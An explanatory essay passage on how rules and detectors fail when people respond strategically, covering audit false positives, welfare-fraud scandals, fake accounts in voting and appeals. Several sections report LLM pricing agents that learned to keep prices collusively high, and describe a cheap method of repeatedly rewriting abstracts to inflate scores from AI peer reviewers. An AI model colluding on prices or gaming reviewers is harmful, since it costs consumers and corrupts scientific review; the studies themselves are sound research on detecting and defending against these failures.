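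A threshold can also be unfair to individuals. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that when people respond strategically, a fixed cut-off inevitably breaks the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. The school's rule did this when it treated families with 50 and 51 books differently.

Honest people are sometimes penalised because of the tools they use. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) finds that AI screening systems prefer applications written by particular AI models, regardless of the candidate's quality. An honest applicant who used another model is then at a disadvantage.

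### How much checking is too much?

Audits let a designer keep the acceptance threshold lower, but they can be wrong. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add false positives to their model of a firm that audits applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are qualified and the other 50 can qualify only by faking, which lowers their payoff by 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1, and being caught leaves a faker 2 worse off than being accepted. Each audit of an honest applicant has a 10% chance of wrongly finding her guilty.

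| Audit rate | Correct decisions | Honest applicants wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 59 | 1 |
| 40% | 98 | 2 |
| 80% | 96 | 4 |

An audit rate of 40% is enough to deter faking, so further audits only put honest people at risk. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy is highest at the rate that just deters faking, provided that deterrence is worthwhile. Welfare is also highest at that rate, under a similar condition. If the penalty is very large and audits are very common, qualified people stop applying, because they would rather go without a loan than risk a false accusation.

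In this model, potential cheats care only about the chance of getting caught multiplied by what they would lose. The firm can therefore deter them equally well by auditing 40% of applicants when the stake is 2 or 10% when the stake is 8. It prefers the second option because it pays for fewer audits and wrongly rejects fewer good customers.

A social planner, who also counts the harm to the people accused, may prefer the 40% audit rate. Among 1,000 honest applicants, that rate produces 40 false accusations and the 10% rate produces 10. But if harm grows with the square of the stakes, each of those 10 people suffers 16 times as much, so the total harm is four times as great. When faking becomes more profitable, the planner in this version of the model audits more often and does not change the penalty.

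The disagreement depends on harm growing faster than the penalty. If a fine ten times as large did only ten times as much harm, the planner would want harsh penalties and few checks too. But harm plausibly does grow faster for people with little money, since someone who can pay a $1,000 fine out of savings may lose her home over a $10,000 one.

A firm that ignores false accusations may also audit too often when it can't change the penalty. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulations, the firm's profits were highest at an audit rate of about 80%, while welfare was highest at about 75%.

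### Four public systems that punished the wrong people

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. A letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the minister responsible for compensation, lists five signs of biased treatment by officials: stopping benefits without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, running "zero tolerance" investigations, failing to ask for missing information, and refusing or cutting benefits over the slightest irregularity.

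Some of these are faults of detection, as was the use of nationality in a risk-scoring system, for which the Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority in 2021. But the penalty itself caused much of the harm. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Appeals didn't correct this, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

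Australia's Robodebt scheme failed mainly at detecting who had misreported their income. It took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing. Her average was $1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. People in her position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

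Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Appeals could have stopped it much earlier, since tribunal members repeatedly rejected its method of averaging income. The department applied each decision only to the person who had appealed and kept using the method on everyone else.

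Michigan's unemployment agency failed at all three stages. From 2013 to 2015 it let a computer system called MiDAS decide fraud cases. MiDAS sometimes averaged people's earnings in much the same way. It also sent questions to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and treated no reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, and people who never saw the notice often missed the deadline to appeal. The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone and found that 85% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

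The racial gap in US tax audits came from how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chose whom to check. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record anyone's race. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. Later that year, the IRS told the Senate that its own initial findings also suggested higher audit rates for Black taxpayers.

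Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Targeting the largest sums of unpaid tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise audits that found nothing tended to raise those rates. The second approach directs auditors towards simple returns with errors that are easy to prove, many of them filed by people on low incomes, even though it sounds like a way to protect honest people.

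### What can protect honest people?

Random audits don't single anyone out, and they show how often a detector is wrong. Elzayn and colleagues needed the IRS's random audits as a baseline for judging whom it otherwise chose to audit. But the policy Estornell and colleagues recommend spares anyone whose official records already prove their case, so the burden falls on people with few records, such as recent immigrants or those who work for cash.

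Human review helps if the reviewer brings new information or judgement. Suppose a second check in the opening example has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. Of the 288 flagged users, it would uphold the flags on about 81 cheats and only 4 honest people. If the reviewer instead sees the same misleading evidence, confirms every cheat and clears only half of the honest users, 99 of the 189 people still flagged are honest. Michigan's experience is closer to this second case. The agency reviewed 22,589 fraud findings in which a person had some part and found that 44% were wrong.

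Graded penalties limit the damage from a first mistake. A platform can hold back a payment and ask for evidence before it closes an account. This means checking more often, but the planner in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model prefers this combination.

Compensation can also give a firm better incentives. A firm that had to pay each falsely accused applicant for the full harm would have the same reason as the planner to avoid harsh penalties. This requires somebody to identify the victims and pay them promptly, which the Dutch government has struggled to do.

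*Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2026), a set of government answers to a parliamentary committee, puts the cost of the Dutch compensation programme at about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Just over €1.7 billion of this had gone on the main payments to parents. The government had recognised 43,753 victims by then, but had missed 14,805 of them in its quick first check. Courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

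The office may have to pay a penalty when it misses a deadline, but in June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive. The state secretary accepted that the system could not handle so many victims in time. A penalty can do little to speed up an office that lacks the capacity to decide faster, especially when the money comes from the public budget.

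The programme may also have paid people who were not victims. The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete, because postal records show only that the authority sent a letter, not how the parent replied. She also refused to reassess parents, which she said would cause great unrest. Requiring stricter proof would have excluded some undeserving claimants, but genuine victims would have had to prove their innocence a second time.

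The cost is still growing. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss its target of finishing redress by the end of 2027, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. In their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) write that a court in The Hague published a ruling in November 2026 holding the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

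### The right to reasons and an appeal

A mistaken penalty does much less harm if it is corrected early, and the European Union's Digital Services Act tries to make this possible on online platforms. When a service removes a user's post, makes it less visible, stops payments or suspends an account because the user supposedly broke the law or its terms, it must give clear and specific reasons. The service must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

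Platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and they can't use software alone to decide them. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified independent body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. The Act also requires a form of graded penalty. Before a platform suspends someone for frequently posting plainly illegal content, it must warn them and consider how serious the abuse was and whether it was intentional. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints, and none of this covers banks or benefits offices, which other laws govern.

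Telling users why they were penalised helps cheats as well as honest people, because it shows them what to avoid next time. This drawback may be tolerable if the designer plans for it, as with the robust rule in the Kenyan phone experiment.

An appeal also takes time. A seller who earns $30 a month from an account may not spend a day gathering evidence to get it back, so a low number of appeals doesn't show that a platform's decisions are right. The platform has to learn from the appeals it loses. Otherwise each successful appeal corrects one case and leaves the faulty rule in place, as happened with Robodebt.

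### Honest people also pay for cheating

Designers still have reason to penalise gaming. Milli and colleagues point out that people who game the rules for disaster aid use up supplies that others need. Suppose an agency has 100 parcels for 100 families in need, and 50 other families falsely claim one. If the agency can't tell them apart and draws lots, about 33 families in need go without. If a check stopped all the false claims but wrongly rejected 2% of honest ones, only two families in need would go without.

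A check can do more good than harm even when most of the people it flags are innocent, because it also deters cheating. Suppose that without checks, 3,000 of the platform's 10,000 users would cheat, and each would take $10 from a pool that honest users share. The other 7,000 would lose $30,000 between them, or about $4.30 each. With checks, the 100 remaining cheats take at most $1,000, and the 198 honest users who are wrongly flagged lose, say, $100 each. Honest users as a group then lose at most $20,800, which is $9,200 less than they would lose without checks.

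Those 198 people bear nearly all of that cost. If the platform repaid them and spread the bill over all 9,900 honest users, each would lose about $2.10, less than half of what unchecked cheating would have cost them. Repaying them would require an appeal process good enough to tell the 198 honest users from the 90 cheats the platform flagged with them.

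## Why do designs that work on paper fail in use?

Suppose the platform repaid $100 to every honest user it wrongly flagged. Someone could open 1,000 accounts, break no rules with any of them, and wait for the detector, which wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts, to flag about 20. The platform would then owe her $2,000 for penalties that had cost her nothing. Repayment looked cheap only on the assumption that each account belonged to a different person. Proofs that honesty is the best strategy usually rely on this assumption and on several others about how participants and designers behave.

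### One person with many accounts

Some online organisations let people vote with tokens they have bought. To limit the power of the rich, a rule called quadratic voting gives the owner of w tokens √w votes, so 100 tokens bring 10 votes and 10,000 tokens bring only 100. But someone who splits 100 tokens across 100 wallets gets 100 votes.

Charging for each wallet doesn't solve this. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, show that if each wallet costs c tokens in fees, the best split gives about

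votes = tokens ÷ (2√c)

With a fee of 1 token per wallet, the owner of 100 tokens can get at most 50 votes, by splitting her tokens across 50 wallets. A fee of 4 tokens cuts this maximum to about 25. Under either fee, someone with 100 times as many tokens can still get 100 times as many votes by splitting them across wallets. The square root was supposed to prevent this, but it only reduces the votes of honest people who keep one wallet.

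Bennett and colleagues replayed 50 real votes under quadratic voting. They found that an attacker could have won a $300 million vote at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, by splitting about $75,000 across many wallets. The same money in a single wallet would have bought 1/259 of the votes needed.

Fake identities also undermine rules based on payments. In the hospital example, East and West could get the thorough model for nothing if each claimed it was worth 20. If East can register as two hospitals, it can do this alone. In peer prediction, one person with two accounts can enter the same invented answers in both.

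One defence against fake accounts is to give new accounts little influence. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases run by AI agents, does this until established reviewers have approved an account's work. If a new account has a hundredth of an established member's weight, ten fakes hardly matter, but 10,000 outvote 99 established members. Software can create that many at almost no cost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. That is an average of about 88 agents per person, which isn't cheating in itself but would be a problem in any vote that counted agents rather than people.

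A stronger fix is to make people prove who they are, but this excludes some of them. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes a voting scheme built on the European Union's digital identity wallet, which gives strong guarantees but works only for EU citizens and is not yet fully deployed. Other systems require an introduction from an existing member or in-person attendance at an event. Biometric checks reach more people, but a rater may not want a record linking her body to her opinions. *Fortytwo* (2025) notes privacy and usability problems with proofs of this kind.

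Deposits like those in some training networks need no identity check, but they favour people with money. If each account requires a refundable $100 deposit, someone with $10,000 can open 100 accounts and someone with $50 can't open any.

AI agents make the problem harder. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to them, because an operator can copy an agent almost for free. It is probably most practical to count the verified person behind the agents rather than each agent. Bennett and colleagues suggest keeping token votes but also requiring enough verified people to take part.

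### High prices without an agreement

A strategyproof rule protects against people who lie alone. Rivals who meet repeatedly may not need an agreement to cheat together, so the mutual distrust that designers often count on may not stop them. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 at a competitive one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $15 for one day, before the rival cuts its price too. It gains $5 once and then loses $4 a day for as long as the price war lasts, so a patient shop keeps its price high.

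In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple algorithms could learn to collude on their own, but the algorithms needed about a million rounds to do so. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices change about once an hour, and at that rate a million rounds would take about 114 years.

Language models are much quicker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in 42 runs of 300 rounds each. They used two versions of the instructions, which both told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and never suggested cooperating. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both. When the instructions simply stressed profit, the firms' total profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned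 that undercutting a rival usually sells more.

The agents sometimes wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this concern affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a warning against price wars. The agent then set a higher price. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

This kind of collusion depends on the sellers being alike. In the experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent cared only about the short term, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by 3%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one did little to reduce collusion, because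 the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices depend on the set-up as well as on the model and its instructions. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who reads only the instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

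Some evidence comes from real markets, although it concerns older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study that found higher margins only where all local competitors had adopted such software. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds that margins did not rise at petrol stations with no local rival. If the software had raised margins simply by setting prices better, those stations should have gained too.

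Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three repairs, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the profit-stressing instructions from the GPT-4 experiment:

| Repair | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Damages that grow with past overcharging | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 |

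The damages worked even though the agents received only their reduced profits and no information about the formula. Each figure comes from seven runs, so the ranking is tentative. A real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate exactly and used both to set the damages and to centre the third seller's random prices. Adding a seller also requires somebody to run the new business.

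### When people don't see that honesty pays

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a version of Brier's score that pays in chances to win $8. Participants had to state the probability that the experimenters had picked a red urn and not a blue one. The experimenters had already told them the right answer, so false reports were easy to spot. For someone who knows that the probability is 80%, the choices look like this:

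| Stated probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Participants who saw the chances of winning for each colour gave more false reports than those who didn't, and their reports moved towards 50%. In *Belief Elicitation*, an earlier version of the paper, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) put the error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. When the true chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% seems attractive because it lowers the chance of winning by only 5 percentage points if the colour is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. But red is four times as likely as blue, so the false report lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on average.

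Hiding the numbers reduced false reports, but perhaps only temporarily. Another group, which learned about the payments gradually from feedback after each round, began with as few false reports as the uninformed group and ended with as many as the informed one. A calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the drift towards 50%, but false reports remained common. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, conclude that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs honestly discourage honesty in practice.

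People also misreport when more is at stake. Many school systems and hospitals assign places by a method called deferred acceptance:

1. Each applicant applies to her first choice.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and each hospital compares them with those it is holding.
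4. This continues until nobody has anywhere left to apply.

If an applicant's first choice rejects her, she has the same chance at her second choice as if she had ranked it first, so honest ranking is her best strategy whatever other applicants do. Yet when *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018) simulated the American system for placing new doctors, 23.3% of participants ranked programmes in a way that could only cost them money. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) cites real applicants who gave up tuition waivers and stipends by ranking a place without funding above the same place with funding, which unusual tastes can hardly explain.

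Teaching people how the method works doesn't seem to help them see that honesty is safe. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, trained 542 people in one of five ways. Of those who learned the full procedure, 76% could work out an outcome correctly at the first attempt. But that group scored only 56% on a test of whether honesty was safe, compared with 54% for people who had learned almost nothing. Another group learned from a shorter explanation that other people's rankings determine which places you can get, and that you then receive whichever of those you ranked highest. They scored 71%. Even so, the share of honest rankings ranged only from 48% to 59% across the five groups, though people who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test were mostly honest.

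The economist Shengwu Li proposed changing the mechanism instead. In 2017 he called a design "obviously strategy-proof" if, whenever someone is about to depart from honest play, the best she could get by departing is no better than the worst she could get by staying honest. A sealed second-price auction fails this test. If Ann honestly bids 10, she might win nothing, and if she bids 9, she might win the item for 1. She has to work out that, against the same rival bids, bidding 10 would also have won her the item for 1.

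Ann doesn't need this reasoning if the auctioneer raises the price until one bidder is left. If she drops out at 7, she gets nothing, and if she stays until 10, she can't do worse than nothing. In Li's experiments, people played honestly more often in this kind of auction. However, deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version in general. A live auction also takes longer and lets bidders watch each other, which makes collusion easier.

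### Work that the score leaves out

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding one task can harm work on another that nobody measures. Suppose a laboratory employs a rater for ten hours to label chatbot answers and write notes on what is wrong with them. The first five hours on each task are worth $20 an hour to the laboratory, and any further hours are worth $5 an hour. On a flat wage she doesn't mind which task she does and spends five hours on each, so her work is worth $200.

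The laboratory then offers a bonus for each label, because software can count labels but can't judge notes. She spends all ten hours labelling, so her work is now worth 5 × $20 + 5 × $5 = $125, and the laboratory also has to pay the bonus. Counting the labels more accurately would not change this.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a designer may do best to weaken or remove the reward for the measured task. The designer can also give the two tasks to different people and pay a bonus only for labels. Flat pay relies on people doing decent work without a bonus, and many of the Halloween players did tell the truth without one.

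Something similar can happen to an AI adviser. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, describe one that is rewarded for seeming helpful during a conversation, because the designer can't see how the user's decision turns out. Such an adviser may emphasise whatever is surprising about a product, since surprises make its advice seem valuable. In their example, every statement is true and the user still gains nothing from the advice. They suggest asking users, after they have acted, how satisfied they are. This would have tested the praise for the restaurant plan better than an immediate thumbs-up, but the company might have to wait years for the answer.

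### When faking costs a dollar

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily researchers could influence the AI systems that some conferences use to review papers. A program wrote four new versions of a paper's abstract, had an AI reviewer score each several times, kept the best and repeated this for five rounds. It changed only the abstract, leaving about 96% of the paper the same. The process took about five minutes and cost $1.

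The main test used 80 papers that conferences had rejected. With the best of three rewriting strategies, the program raised ratings by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of them. The average gain for those papers on a ten-point scale was 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, though the science hadn't changed. The method also worked on reviewers it had not practised against, but less often. It was less effective on 20 longer journal papers, succeeding with 20% for one reviewer and 5% for the other.

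Authors may be able to raise their scores from AI reviewers without practice. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model papers with their AI reviews and asked it to rewrite each paper once. Scores rose by 0.45 on average. They note that this breaks no current conference policy.

Cheap faking weakens any rule that relies on cost to separate people. When books cost $10 each, the school could keep out every undeserving family by asking for 149 books, and meeting that requirement would cost a deserving family $82 on average. If families could fake a book for 10 cents, the school would have to ask for 5,099, and deserving families would spend an average of $492 on a place worth $500. If some families could fake books even more cheaply than others, no requirement would separate deserving families from undeserving ones.

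Audits hold up better when faking gets easier. In the example of the applicant who could earn a credential for 0.6 or fake her assets for 0.2, the firm had to audit 20% of asset claims. If the 0.2 fell to zero, the firm would have to audit 30%. But audits only catch false claims, and a rewritten abstract may contain none. Li and colleagues recommend testing AI reviewers against such rewrites before deployment and keeping people in charge of decisions. Human reviewers are slow and inconsistent, but authors can't quickly test 20 versions of an abstract on them.

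### When the designer breaks its word

The revelation principle works only if the designer uses honest reports as promised. If Peter tells Erika that her piano is worth $700 to him, and she can still choose the price, she will ask for nearly $700. Peter expects this, so he won't tell her.

A designer who keeps improving the rule can cause the same problem. If Maria expects the lender to raise its standard each time applicants pay down their debts, she has less reason to pay down hers. The lender could promise to keep the rule for two years, but this would also give Tom two years to exploit it.

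Secret rules can reduce gaming, as they did in Kenya, but they leave honest people unsure what the rules are and make broken promises hard to detect. Baumann and colleagues note that conferences rarely disclose how they use AI to screen papers. A designer can often publish the rule and keep only the method of checking secret. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, let some reviewers agree in advance not to use language models, then used watermarked PDFs to catch those who broke that agreement. It flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

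Some designers also profit from the behaviour they are supposed to police. A marketplace that takes a $5 commission on every sale earns it on fraudulent sales too. If a $2 audit stops a fraud that would have cost a buyer $50, the marketplace loses $7, counting the audit and the lost commission, unless the fraud would have driven buyers away. A designer that keeps the fines it collects has a reason to tolerate some cheating and to ignore false positives. Paying the fines to victims removes that reason. United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* argues that every large automated market in Africa should have to pass a stress test before launch and answer to a named regulator that can withdraw it.

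Madmon and Tennenholtz propose in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026) that a mediator should step in earlier, when people choose which AI agents to use. In their example, two parties send agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. Without a mediator, both choose cheap models and the second adds the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, but each would then gain by changing its own choice.

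If a mediator bans the tool, the two parties get 4.62 and 3.85. This raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second party loses slightly. Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from real negotiations between 13 language models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the total by 11%, but the mediator also had to exclude one Gemini model. Otherwise, both sides might settle on that model and do worse than with no mediator. Vouchers for following the mediator's recommendations raised the total by 30%.

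A mediator can do harm, and people outside the negotiation may lose. Choosing a mediator is also hard because the platform best placed to restrict the choice of models may be selling those models. Even a neutral mediator has to decide whose gains to count. If it counted only the profits of two competing shops, it would recommend agents that keep prices high.
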